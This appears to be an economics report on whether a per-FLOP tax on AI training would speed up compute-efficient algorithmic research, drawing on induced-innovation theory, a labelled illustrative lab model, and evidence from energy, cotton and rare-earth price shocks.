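# Whether a Compute Tax Would Accelerate Compute-Efficient Algorithmic Research

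## What a compute tax is and why it might speed up efficiency research

A compute tax is a charge on the arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial-intelligence (AI) model. Developers would pay a fixed sum for every operation, with the aim of lowering the risk of a catastrophe from very capable AI. No government levies such a tax. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computing, so taxing it should lead to fewer or smaller training runs. But developers could also respond by looking for algorithms that need fewer operations. If the tax prompted that search, developers might perform fewer taxable operations while the danger stayed about the same.

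### FLOP, training compute and danger

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small quantities. A compute tax would apply to the total number of FLOPs, not to FLOP/s, which is the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

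Today's leading AI models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers run data through the network and change the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute, C. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it depends on the design of the network, the number of weights, the volume and quality of the data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. Training compute excludes inference, the computing done each time somebody uses the finished model.

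A tax needs a measurable base, and the danger from AI can't be measured directly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe from frontier AI inherently speculative. Training compute is a workable proxy because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the general performance of AI models improves predictably as developers use more of it. Compute is also unusually easy to regulate. Data, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and a regulator can find a large data centre, measure the computation it performs and block it from getting new hardware.

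The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order 14110 both treat training compute as a sign of capability and risk, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

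Training compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, though. Sastry and colleagues write that governing AI through compute is limited partly because small, specialised models can have dangerous capabilities, and because algorithms and hardware keep improving. A better algorithm makes a model more capable without the developer spending more, so two models trained a few years apart with the same compute can differ considerably in what they can do.

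### What governments were considering in late 2026

American politicians and journalists now often talk about a "compute tax", but they usually mean something different from what this report means. 聯合新聞網's *課徵算力稅 美國主流議題*, a Taiwanese account of the American debate, describes two main versions, a tax on data-centre operators and a tax on the tokens that customers use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies bill by the token. In the same article, the economist Anton Korinek gives two reasons for taxing compute: to raise revenue and to restrain its use by making it more expensive. Most current proposals are meant to raise revenue.

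The most advanced of these proposals in Congress is a draft from Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (October 2026) presented it as an excise tax on data-centre operators that would fund help for workers. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the tax would apply to gross revenue. The rate is undecided but would be higher for data centres that serve the largest cloud companies. Senator Ruben Gallego's policy paper proposes a tax of 10 per cent of gross revenue. Senator Bernie Moreno would tax away any incentives a data centre receives from state and local governments. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax that rises with a data centre's energy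 use, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data-centre electricity.

In late November, there was more activity on taxing data centres but none on taxing training. President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad but gave no details, according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), another law firm's assessment, says it would be easier for Congress to start by withdrawing existing tax breaks than by adopting the Wyden excise.

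None of these measures charges for training FLOP. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalogue that runs from water fees to wealth taxes, doesn't list a FLOP charge by name either; its nearest entries are taxes on computer equipment, chips, cloud computing and tokens. The FLOP tax is discussed mainly in academic papers and legal commentary. Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax but treat a FLOP tax as a serious alternative, which they rate as easy to audit but risky for innovation. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions in passing a tax on each company's FLOP as one way to penalise inefficiency. Faivre and Cen suggest frontier training compute as a possible base for a levy that would fund oversight.

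The tax base determines what a company can do to pay less. A tax on data-centre revenue shrinks when server time gets cheaper, and an electricity tax shrinks with better chips and cooling. A token tax does not apply to training a model. Cheaper or more energy-efficient chips do not reduce a charge per training FLOP. A laboratory can lawfully lower that charge only by performing fewer operations or by performing them in another jurisdiction. Of these taxes, the FLOP charge should therefore encourage more efficient algorithms most directly, though this is a deduction from its design and nobody has observed it.

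Proposals to tax training in order to slow AI down date back to at least 2023, when Joshua Sammet and William Wale wrote one for a hackathon on AI governance. Their tax on large training runs was meant to delay artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability. The formula multiplies the number of weights by the bytes of training data and by a rate that depends on the type of data, then subtracts an allowance so that small projects pay nothing. In an example with no allowance, they set the rate so that the tax on a model with 175 billion weights and 45 terabytes of training text would be $1 billion, about 200 times what they assumed its training cost. At that rate, the tax on a small network that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents.

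Although Sammet and Wale did not tax FLOP directly, their tax would fall on nearly the same thing for ordinary language models, whose training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by data. They expected the authorities to keep adjusting the rate as the technology advanced. One reader objected that danger from AI does not add up the way carbon emissions do. The first company to train a model beyond the existing frontier adds a lot of risk, and the next to train an equal one adds less, yet both would owe the same tax.

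### How the tax could reward better algorithms

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP and pays one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, so the run costs $100 million. A tax of 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP would raise the cost to $150 million.

Now suppose its researchers could find an algorithm that produces the same model with half the FLOP. The discovery would save $50 million on this run without the tax and $75 million with it. If the research costs $60 million and serves only this run, it is profitable only with the tax. This incentive is the reason to think a compute tax would speed up efficiency research. Economists call the general hypothesis induced innovation, meaning that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors put more effort into finding ways to use less of it. The example assumes that the laboratory still wants the same model after the tax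 and that the research costs no more than before, though both assumptions are open to doubt.

Two further quantities make it possible to state the problem exactly. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is how much capability a FLOP buys relative to some base year. If A is 1 in the base year and 2 today, a laboratory needs half as many FLOP today for the same result. Effective compute, E, combines the two:

E = A × C

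If a laboratory has 10^26 FLOP and A equals 1, doubling A halves the FLOP needed for a given result. The laboratory can then train a model that would previously have required 2 × 10^26 FLOP, just as if it had doubled its compute. Effective compute is a rough proxy for capability, and a better one than C alone, but the tax falls on C.

Others have noticed that taxes and limits on compute could speed up efficiency research, but they disagree about whether that would be good. Faivre and Cen, writing in July 2026 about taxes on electricity and water, list more efficient training as a possible benefit. A year earlier, Peter Barnett considered that limits on compute might lead to algorithmic progress, which would weaken the limits.

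The two views are compatible because they concern different harms. An algorithm that trains the same model with half the electricity reduces both the tax and the strain on the power grid, but it does not reduce the harm the model can do. Faivre and Cen's condition covers both cases: switching to an untaxed alternative serves the purpose of a corrective tax only if it lowers the harm on balance and does not merely move it outside the tax base. Irwin and colleagues make a parallel point about running models. If a provider learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOP, its FLOP tax halves, but those tokens still displace the same amount of work. They are concerned with lost jobs, but the same reasoning applies to training and catastrophic risk.

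### Three claims that can come apart

The worry that a compute tax would defeat itself contains three claims:

1. The tax redirects research. Laboratories put more effort into efficiency, and A grows faster than it would have without the tax.
2. The efficiency gains shrink the taxed quantity. Because A is higher, laboratories use fewer FLOP, over and above the cut that the tax causes directly.
3. Capability and risk end up higher than they would have been without the tax.

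Redirection, the most intuitive of these, could fail because laboratories discover better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute. If the tax covers experiments as well as the final training run, it raises both the reward for efficiency research and the cost of doing it.

Even if A grows faster, the amount of taxed compute may not shrink. A lab that doubles A can halve its training run, get the same model and pay half the tax. Or it can keep the run at 10^26 FLOP, pay the full tax and get a model with twice the effective compute. It might also choose a larger run, since each unit of effective compute now costs half as much. Revenue holds up best when the efficiency gain adds most to capability. A finance ministry and a safety regulator would therefore interpret the same receipts differently, and a shrinking tax base is not by itself evidence that the tax has failed to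 reduce risk.

The tax raises AI capability only if the gain in algorithmic efficiency, A, more than offsets the loss of training compute. Suppose the tax leaves training compute at 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Effective compute then exceeds its no-tax level only if A is more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times what it would have been. If the tax raises A by 20 per cent, which would be a considerable success for induced innovation, effective compute is still only 0.7 × 1.2, or 84 per cent, of the no-tax level, so the tax would have sped up efficiency research but slowed AI progress overall.

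Each comparison is with a world at the same date that has no tax. Algorithms improve even without a tax, so a comparison with the day before the tax began would credit it with discoveries that were already coming. Risk also does not rise and fall exactly with effective compute. A training run happens once, in one company's data centre, but a better algorithm can spread to developers who were never taxed.

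## How a higher price for compute changes the return on efficiency research

The idea of induced innovation goes back to "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks had noticed that most inventions seemed to save labour and that it was hard to name important ones that saved capital. He thought this was because capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour force for several centuries, making labour relatively expensive. He called a change in relative prices "itself a spur to invention", and expected inventors to economise on whatever had become more expensive. He didn't test this, but he considered two rival explanations and found neither sufficient. Labour-saving inventions might attract more notice because they cause more social friction, or the physics and mechanics of the period might have happened to favour machinery.

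Hicks saw invention as one of three ways to move away from an expensive input. Producers can also make more of the goods that need little of it, or adopt known methods that were unprofitable at the old prices. A laboratory facing a compute tax has the same choices. It could sell smaller, specialised models, spend more on cleaning its training data, or put more researchers to work on algorithms. Cleaning the data gets more capability from each FLOP, so it raises A without any new discovery. A rise in A after a tax would therefore not prove that the tax had sped up research.

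Hicks also distinguished "induced" inventions, which a price change brings about, from "autonomous" ones, which would have come anyway. Some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known of them. Hicks thought the second kind was probably uncommon, but a better training algorithm will often belong to it. An algorithm that produces the same model with half the FLOP and needs nothing extra saves money whatever a FLOP costs, so a laboratory would keep using it after the government repealed the tax. The laboratory might stop using an algorithm that saves FLOP by requiring more data or more of its engineers' time.

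### Price and market size

A higher price for an input makes each unit more worth saving, but it also reduces the number of units in use. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) includes both sides in a theory of where research goes. It distinguishes a price effect, which draws inventors towards scarce inputs, from a market-size effect, which draws them towards abundant ones. An invention that makes an input more productive earns more when people use a lot of that input.

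Which of the two effects is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose compute becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to a laboratory's other inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5, the laboratory uses about 5 per cent less compute relative to those inputs, so its relative spending on compute rises by about 5 per cent. The price effect is larger, and research shifts towards using compute more efficiently. With an elasticity of 2, relative use of compute falls by about 17 per cent and relative spending on it falls by about 9 per cent, so research shifts away from compute efficiency. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel out.

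Taxes on fuels work through the same mechanism. Lazkano and Pham's *Which Fossil Fuel Taxes Promote Innovation in Renewable Electricity Generation?* uses a model of this kind to show that a tax on fossil fuel encourages invention in renewable energy if the two are good substitutes and discourages it if they are complements. In electricity patents from 1963 to 2011, a 10 per cent rise in the coal price was associated with a 3.6 per cent fall in renewable innovation. Lazkano and Pham think this is because wind and solar power need coal plants to fill gaps in supply. But renewable energy is an alternative to the taxed input, while efficiency research makes the taxed input itself more productive, so it can respond differently.

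A higher price for compute could also redirect research without increasing the total amount. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1998) found that energy prices influenced the direction of innovation in air conditioners and water heaters, but apparently not its overall rate.

### When scarcity discourages invention

Acemoglu's later paper, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), examines the amount of invention rather than its direction. It starts from the historian H. J. Habakkuk's claim that American industry advanced faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. The claim is plausible, but scarcity could also discourage invention, either by leaving fewer workers to use a new machine or by lowering the profits of the firms that might buy one.

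In Acemoglu's main model, a monopolist designs a technology and sells machines that embody it. The monopolist keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would cost more than it earns. If labour becomes scarcer, the monopolist improves the technology further only if improvements are worth more with fewer workers. Improvements are worth more with fewer workers exactly when better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Acemoglu calls such technology "strongly labor saving". If better technology raises the marginal product of labour instead, scarcity discourages invention.

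Acemoglu shows that a minimum wage above the market level has the same effects as a scarcity of workers, provided that employers still want fewer workers at higher wages once technology has adjusted. The result is relevant to a compute tax, which also raises what users pay for an input.

The condition is hard to meet in many standard models. The Cobb-Douglas function, a common description of production, raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. In this function, better technology always makes an extra worker more productive, so a scarcity of workers always discourages improvements in technology.

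The closest parallel to algorithmic efficiency is what economists call labour-augmenting technology, which makes one worker count as more than one, just as a higher A makes one FLOP count as more than one. When doubling both labour and capital doubles output, Acemoglu's condition for scarcity to encourage this technology becomes

s < (1 − σ)/σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and s is spending on labour divided by spending on capital. If σ is 0.5, firms must spend less on labour than on capital. If σ is 1 or more, no value of s will do.

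With compute in place of labour, the same formula sets a condition that is hard to meet for a developer whose main cost is compute. If compute made up three-quarters of its costs, s would be 3 and σ would have to be below 0.25, so compute would have to be very hard to replace with anything else.

Acemoglu treats carbon taxes separately because carbon is a by-product of production, not an input that firms buy. In that version of the model, a higher tax always increases the return on green technology. This result does not carry over directly to compute, because a better algorithm makes each taxed FLOP more useful and so gives the laboratory a reason to buy more of them, whereas a filter on a chimney removes the taxed pollution.

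### A model of one laboratory

A small model shows how these forces would work inside a single laboratory. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. The laboratory chooses its training compute, C, and its algorithmic efficiency, A, to maximise

V(AC) − PC − kA^γ

V(AC) is the finished model's value to the laboratory, which depends on effective compute, E = AC. P is the price per FLOP including any tax, so PC is the compute bill. The last term, kA^γ, is the cost of the research needed to reach efficiency A. The constant k sets the scale of that cost, and γ sets how steeply it rises with A. If γ is 2, raising A by one per cent adds about two per cent to research spending. For simplicity, this expression leaves out the taxed compute that research uses.

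Each extra unit of effective compute, E, is worth less to the laboratory than the one before. Its value is proportional to E^(−1/ε), where ε is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the laboratory cuts its effective compute when the cost per unit rises by one per cent. A unit costs P/A, the price of a FLOP divided by the effective compute each FLOP provides. The elasticity must also be below γ + 1, because otherwise efficiency gains would increase demand so much that the laboratory would want to invest in research without limit.

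If A rises by one per cent, the laboratory can train the same model with about one per cent fewer FLOP. The gain is therefore worth one per cent of the compute bill. Achieving it costs γ per cent of what the laboratory spends on research. At the best choice of A the two are equal:

PC = γkA^γ

With γ at 2, the laboratory spends twice as much on compute as on efficiency research. Since the tax changes neither k nor γ, the laboratory will spend more on research only if its compute bill rises. A higher price per FLOP may not raise the bill, because the laboratory may cut its compute use so much that it pays less in total.

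The return on developing a more efficient algorithm depends on the total compute bill for every training run that will use it, including future ones. A tax that laboratories expect to be temporary would therefore have less effect on research than a permanent one at the same rate.

To find the size of the response, suppose P rises by one per cent and A changes by a per cent. The cost of a unit of effective compute then rises by (1 − a) per cent, so the laboratory cuts E by ε(1 − a) per cent. Its compute bill, which is the cost per unit times E, changes by (1 − ε)(1 − a) per cent. The equation above requires the bill to change by γa per cent, in step with research spending. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for a gives the responses to a one per cent rise in P:

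Change in A, in per cent: (1 − ε)/(γ + 1 − ε)

Change in E, in per cent: −γε/(γ + 1 − ε)

The change in C is the change in E minus the change in A. Efficiency rises if ε is below 1 and falls if ε is above 1. Effective compute falls in both cases.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on 10^26 FLOP and $50 million on efficiency research, γ is 2, and a tax raises the price of a FLOP by 50 per cent. The table compounds the response to a one per cent price rise over the full increase, so when ε is 0.5, for example, A is multiplied by 1.5^0.2.

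| Demand elasticity (ε) | Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute (C) | Effective compute (E) | Compute bill with tax | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14% | −13% | no change | $131 million | $66 million |
| 0.5 | +8% | −22% | −15% | $118 million | $59 million |
| 1 | no change | −33% | −33% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1.5 | −13% | −49% | −56% | $76 million | $38 million |

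An elasticity of zero means that a laboratory would build the same model whatever it costs. A tax encourages efficiency research most in this case, but a 50 per cent rise in the price of compute still raises A by only 14 per cent.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the tax does lead the laboratory to do more efficiency research, but this offsets only a small part of the tax's effect on capability. Effective compute falls by 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the laboratory had been unable to improve its algorithms. The research also reduces the number of taxed FLOP further, by 22 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

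At an elasticity of 1.5, the tax reduces effective compute more when the laboratory can adjust its research. With A fixed, effective compute would fall by 46 per cent. But because the laboratory trains much less under the tax, better algorithms are worth less to it, so it also cuts research and effective compute falls by 56 per cent.

Acemoglu's condition has the same threshold in this model, ε = 1. The value of one more FLOP to the laboratory is proportional to A^(1 − 1/ε)C^(−1/ε). When ε is below 1, better algorithms (a higher A) lower that value, so they are "strongly compute saving" and a higher price for compute encourages them. When ε is above 1, better algorithms raise that value and a higher price discourages them.

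A laboratory with a fixed compute budget behaves like the case of ε = 1. After the tax, its $100 million buys two-thirds as many FLOP, but a one per cent efficiency gain is still worth as much as adding one per cent to the budget, so the return on research does not change. The same is true if the fixed sum also has to cover research. A laboratory that has $150 million in total and wants as much effective compute as possible would spend $100 million on compute and $50 million on research with or without the tax.

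These numbers also depend on γ, which is a guess. With ε at 0.5 and γ at 1, so that efficiency is easier to improve, A rises by 14 per cent and E falls by 13 per cent. With γ at 4, A rises by only 5 per cent and E falls by about 16 per cent. In every case, the tax causes a one-off change in the level of efficiency. The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a tax would also make efficiency grow faster.

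### Why effective compute falls in every case

The fall in effective compute does not depend on the particular formulas. Suppose a laboratory has found the cheapest combination of compute and research for producing a given amount of effective compute. If the price of a FLOP rises by a tiny amount, the laboratory's total cost rises by that amount times the number of FLOP it uses. If producing more effective compute takes more FLOP, the price rise adds more to the cost of a large model than to the cost of a small one. Each additional unit of effective compute therefore costs more, so the laboratory buys fewer.

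This is a general property of firms that minimise their costs. The effect of an input's price on marginal cost equals the effect of output on demand for that input (Maloney, 2003, lecture notes). A rise in an input's price can therefore increase a firm's output only if the firm uses less of that input as it produces more. Economists call this an inferior input and have studied the possibility since at least *Inferior Inputs and the Theory of the Firm* (Bear, 1965). Labour in the car industry may be an example. *A production function with an inferior input* cites the industry's growing use of robots and machines, alongside a fall in labour, while it was expanding.

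In the laboratory model, compute is never an inferior input, because the cheapest way to get more effective compute always includes using more FLOP. The value of γ affects only the proportions. When γ is 2, the cheapest way to double effective compute is to use 59 per cent more FLOP and raise A by 26 per cent.

*On inferior inputs and marginal returns* (Bertoletti and Rampa, 2013) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for an input to be inferior: the other input has increasing marginal returns, and using more of one input does not raise the marginal productivity of the other. Research might well have increasing returns over some range. But the second condition fails because E is A multiplied by C, so research always makes an extra FLOP more productive.

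The argument assumes that the laboratory pays for its own research and keeps all the benefits. Acemoglu compares economies where this holds with economies where it doesn't. If competitive firms choose their own technology and nobody else gains from it, a small induced change in technology cannot raise net output, because the firms had already chosen the technology that maximised it. An induced improvement can raise net output if knowledge spills over to other firms or if a monopolist has been supplying too little technology.

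In one of his numerical examples with a monopolist, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Employment then falls by almost half, and the index of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Net output falls if the monopolist's machines account for nearly all of production and rises if they account for very little. Similarly, if efficiency research benefits other laboratories, a compute tax could have effects that a model of a single laboratory leaves out.

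### Large research projects

Compute can become an inferior input when efficiency gains come in large steps. The research project from the earlier example again costs $60 million and halves the FLOP needed for any given model, but the laboratory can now also change the size of its model. The laboratory's demand elasticity is 0.5, and without the project or the tax it would train with 10^26 FLOP for $100 million.

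Without the tax, the project is worth $58.6 million, just under its $60 million cost, so the laboratory does not pursue it. The project saves $50 million on the original run, and the remaining $8.6 million is the benefit of training a larger model once effective compute is cheaper. With a 50 per cent tax, the project is worth $71.7 million and the laboratory goes ahead.

A unit of effective compute that used to cost a dollar then costs 75 cents, because the price of a FLOP has risen by half while the number of FLOP needed has halved. The laboratory trains a model with 15 per cent more effective compute than without the tax, using 42 per cent fewer FLOP. In this example the tax makes AI more capable even with only one laboratory and no spillovers.

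This happens only if three conditions coincide. The efficiency gain has to be larger than the price rise, or effective compute would not become cheaper. Demand has to be inelastic enough for the tax to make the project more valuable. The project also has to cost between $58.6 million and $71.7 million. The laboratory would have done a cheaper project without the tax, and a more expensive one would be unprofitable even with it.

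With an elasticity of 1.5, a tax can instead make a research project unprofitable. Halving the FLOP would be worth $83 million to the laboratory without the tax and $68 million with it, so the laboratory would do research costing $75 million only if there were no tax.

A regulator would not know in advance what the next efficiency gain will cost. Suppose that, for the laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5, any cost between zero and $150 million is equally likely. In about 9 per cent of cases, the tax leads the laboratory to do a project it would otherwise have skipped, and its effective compute rises. In all other cases its effective compute falls. The average change across all cases is a fall of about 16 per cent.

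## What energy, cotton and rare-earth prices did to invention

Economists have tested Hicks's hypothesis mainly on energy, whose price rose steeply in the 1970s and early 1980s. Patent records and mail-order catalogues show how inventors and manufacturers responded. Other tests use a few sudden shortages of raw materials, such as cotton in the 1860s and rare earths in 2010.

For a compute tax, how much invention responded to higher prices matters more than whether it responded. A unit of effective compute costs P/A, where P is the price of a FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency. When a tax raises P, this cost stays the same only if A rises by the same percentage, which means an elasticity of A with respect to P of one. If the elasticity is lower, effective compute becomes more expensive and the tax still restrains the laboratory.

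### Patents after the oil shocks

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, the economist David Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how inventors reacted to energy prices. He found that higher prices and greater usefulness of existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on energy-related invention. In a draft of the article, Popp (1999) sorted the patents into 22 groups, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for saving it, such as reusing industrial waste heat. He measured each group as a share of all successful American patent applications filed in the same year, so that a change in patent law affecting every field alike would not distort the result.

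In the draft's estimates, which differ from those in the published article, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices increased the energy groups' share of patents by about 1.3 per cent in the same year and by a further 4.6 per cent a year later. When Popp analysed supply and energy-saving technologies separately, the same-year elasticity was 1.08 for supply and 0.80 for energy-saving, far above the pooled figure of 0.125. The gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on how the groups are combined.

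For the supply technologies, the previous year's price had a negative effect. Popp's explanation is that inventors already knew how to build many of these devices before the crisis and introduced them once high prices made them worth selling. Improving established energy-saving technology required new research projects.

Popp found that changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge affected patenting more than changes in energy prices did, moving it by 6.8 per cent in an average year compared with 3.4 per cent. He measured usefulness by how often later patents cited those of a given year, since frequently cited patents probably gave later inventors something to build on. After he adjusted for the age of the patents and for changes in citing habits, newer patents in most groups attracted fewer citations than older ones, which he took as a sign of diminishing returns to energy research. Patenting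 in most groups peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp concluded that a carbon tax would quickly produce a burst of patents, but probably a short one.

The price effect depends on this adjustment for knowledge. When Popp replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, both price effects for the energy-saving technologies became negative. He took this as proof that the citation data were necessary, since the usefulness of knowledge does not fall steadily. A sceptic could equally say that the result is only as reliable as the citation measure.

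Later studies with other data also found that invention responded to prices. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used patents and industry-level energy prices from 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, industries produced 3.4 per cent more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 per cent. If both estimates are right, other inventions fell by a little over 1 per cent, so part of the increase in green inventions came from effort moved away from other inventions.

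Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few individual inventors held patents in both clean and dirty energy, which suggests that few switch between them. They still estimated that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon (the damage its emissions do) would increase clean patenting by about a third in the medium run. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that car-industry firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, shifted their patents towards clean technologies, but firms with a history of dirty invention tended to continue with it.

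### Energy use in appliances and in the whole economy

Newell and colleagues measured energy efficiency directly, in products Americans could buy, whereas patents do not show how much energy anyone saved. They used Sears catalogues to collect the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners offered between 1958 and 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993.

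The products on sale could become more efficient in three ways. Overall progress lets manufacturers make a product that is both cheaper and more efficient. Directional progress reduces the extra cost of an efficient model compared with a wasteful one. In model substitution, manufacturers offer more of the efficient designs they already know how to make, which requires no new technology.

The finding that energy prices changed the direction of progress but not its overall rate holds only for air conditioners, and the evidence is weaker for central units than for room units. In water heaters, prices had no measurable effect on the direction or the rate. In room air conditioners, a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices reduced the extra cost of efficiency by about a tenth. Model substitution also responded to prices, especially after the government required labels showing each appliance's energy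 use.

Newell and colleagues derive how much efficiency should respond to prices. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds b per cent to the cost of making the appliance. The best response to a 1 per cent rise in the energy price is then a gain in efficiency of

1/(1 + b) per cent

This result matches that of the one-laboratory model when demand elasticity is zero, except that b replaces γ. The response is always below one because efficiency always costs something. The table's predictions use the 1975 cost of efficiency.

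| Product | b in 1975 | Predicted response | Measured response | Efficiency gain since 1973 | Part due to energy prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 30% | 8 points |
| Central air conditioners | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 59% | 16 points |
| Gas water heaters | 3.92 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 11% | 5 points |

The gains cover the period up to 1993, or up to 1988 for central air conditioners. For room air conditioners and water heaters, the measured response to energy prices applies to the years when these products carried labels. Before labeling, energy prices had no statistically significant effect on either product.

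All three measured responses are below one, but the margins of error for the air conditioners include one, so the data do not rule out a response that cancels the price rise. The water-heater response is clearly smaller. Efficient water heaters were expensive to make, and manufacturers did little to improve them even though the relative price of gas rose by 69 per cent between 1973 and 1993.

The relative price of electricity rose by 24 per cent between 1973 and 1993. In room air conditioners, the efficiency gains induced by this increase offset roughly a third of it. Total efficiency rose by 30 per cent, so the electricity for a given amount of cooling cost slightly less in 1993 than in 1973. Most of the gain came from efficiency standards and from progress that Newell and colleagues could not attribute to either prices or regulation, so comparing only those two years could overstate the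 effect of prices.

The study covers only one retailer and counts every model equally, regardless of sales, so average efficiency can rise merely because a manufacturer drops a wasteful model. It also estimates production costs from catalogue prices, adjusted for the cost of inputs. Air conditioner manufacturers don't pay for the electricity their products use, whereas a laboratory pays for its own compute and would notice the price without a label.

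John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson (2021) estimated that energy-saving technology across the US economy began to advance rapidly when the oil shocks hit. Businesses could do very little to replace energy with capital or labour in the short run, but new technology later allowed them to save much more. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson inferred the state of technology from output, inputs and prices, so their estimate depends on the production function they assumed.

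Casey (2019) makes the related criticism that standard economic models do not match the short-run behaviour of American energy use and may therefore misjudge the effect of an energy tax. He proposes a "putty-clay" model, in which a firm can choose how much energy a machine will need before building it but can hardly change this afterwards. AI training is more flexible, since a laboratory can change its algorithm between runs while keeping the same chips.

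### Cotton and rare earths

The American Civil War cut British textile mills off from most of their usual cotton, so they turned to lower-quality Indian cotton. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) shows that inventors responded with technologies that made Indian cotton more useful. The shortage directed invention towards the substitute rather than towards making American cotton go further. If a compute tax worked like this, laboratories would put their research into getting more from data or human feedback. That could still raise A, but each gain would depend on having more of the untaxed input.

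Rare earths are a more recent example, with much more detailed data. They are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in small quantities for magnets, catalysts, batteries and lighting. China produced 98 per cent of the world's mined supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and later that year it stopped shipments during a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

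Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied what this did to industries that use rare earths. They scored each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much of each element it needs and how hard that element is to replace, then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. They also searched patent titles and abstracts for rare-earth terms and used the language model GPT-4 to pick out inventions that used the elements more efficiently or avoided them.

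Outside China, industries with one standard deviation more exposure had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. In China, where manufacturers still had plentiful supplies, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. One patent came from the Korean firm Daesung Electric, which redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets and gave the recent price increase as a reason. The surge in new patents on rare-earth technologies disappeared after China lifted the restrictions.

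More surprisingly, exports also grew faster in exposed industries. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had annual export growth 0.35 percentage points higher, compared with less exposed industries in the same country and with its own earlier growth. The increase came mainly from larger quantities, not higher prices. Productivity also grew faster in exposed industries.

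These gains are relative, because the method removes anything that affects all industries in a country in a given year. Suppose the restrictions reduced exports by 1 per cent in industries that use many rare earths and by 2 per cent in the others. The method would show a gain for the first group even though exports fell in both. Alfaro and colleagues say in a footnote that their estimates are compatible with a negative average effect.

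To estimate the total effect, they built a model of world trade in which firms can direct their research. They represented China's restrictions as an export tax that tripled the price abroad relative to the price in China. As in Acemoglu's theory, the direction of research depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between rare earths and labour. In eight of twelve manufacturing industries, they estimated this elasticity to be below one, with the lowest value, 0.77, in transport equipment.

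In the model, if technology could not change, the restrictions would have reduced real GDP outside China by 0.041 to 0.076 per cent, depending on the region. With induced innovation, the loss was 0.013 to 0.029 per cent, and China's gain fell from about 0.15 per cent to 0.056 per cent. Innovation therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the damage, but the rest of the world was still worse off than before the restrictions.

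Alfaro and colleagues chose the strength of the model's innovation spillovers to reproduce the patent results, so the model isn't an independent check on those results. The value they needed implies that innovators greatly reduce one another's productivity, perhaps by competing for scarce research resources. In the model, these negative spillovers increase the response to a price rise, and without them the reversal in costs might not occur.

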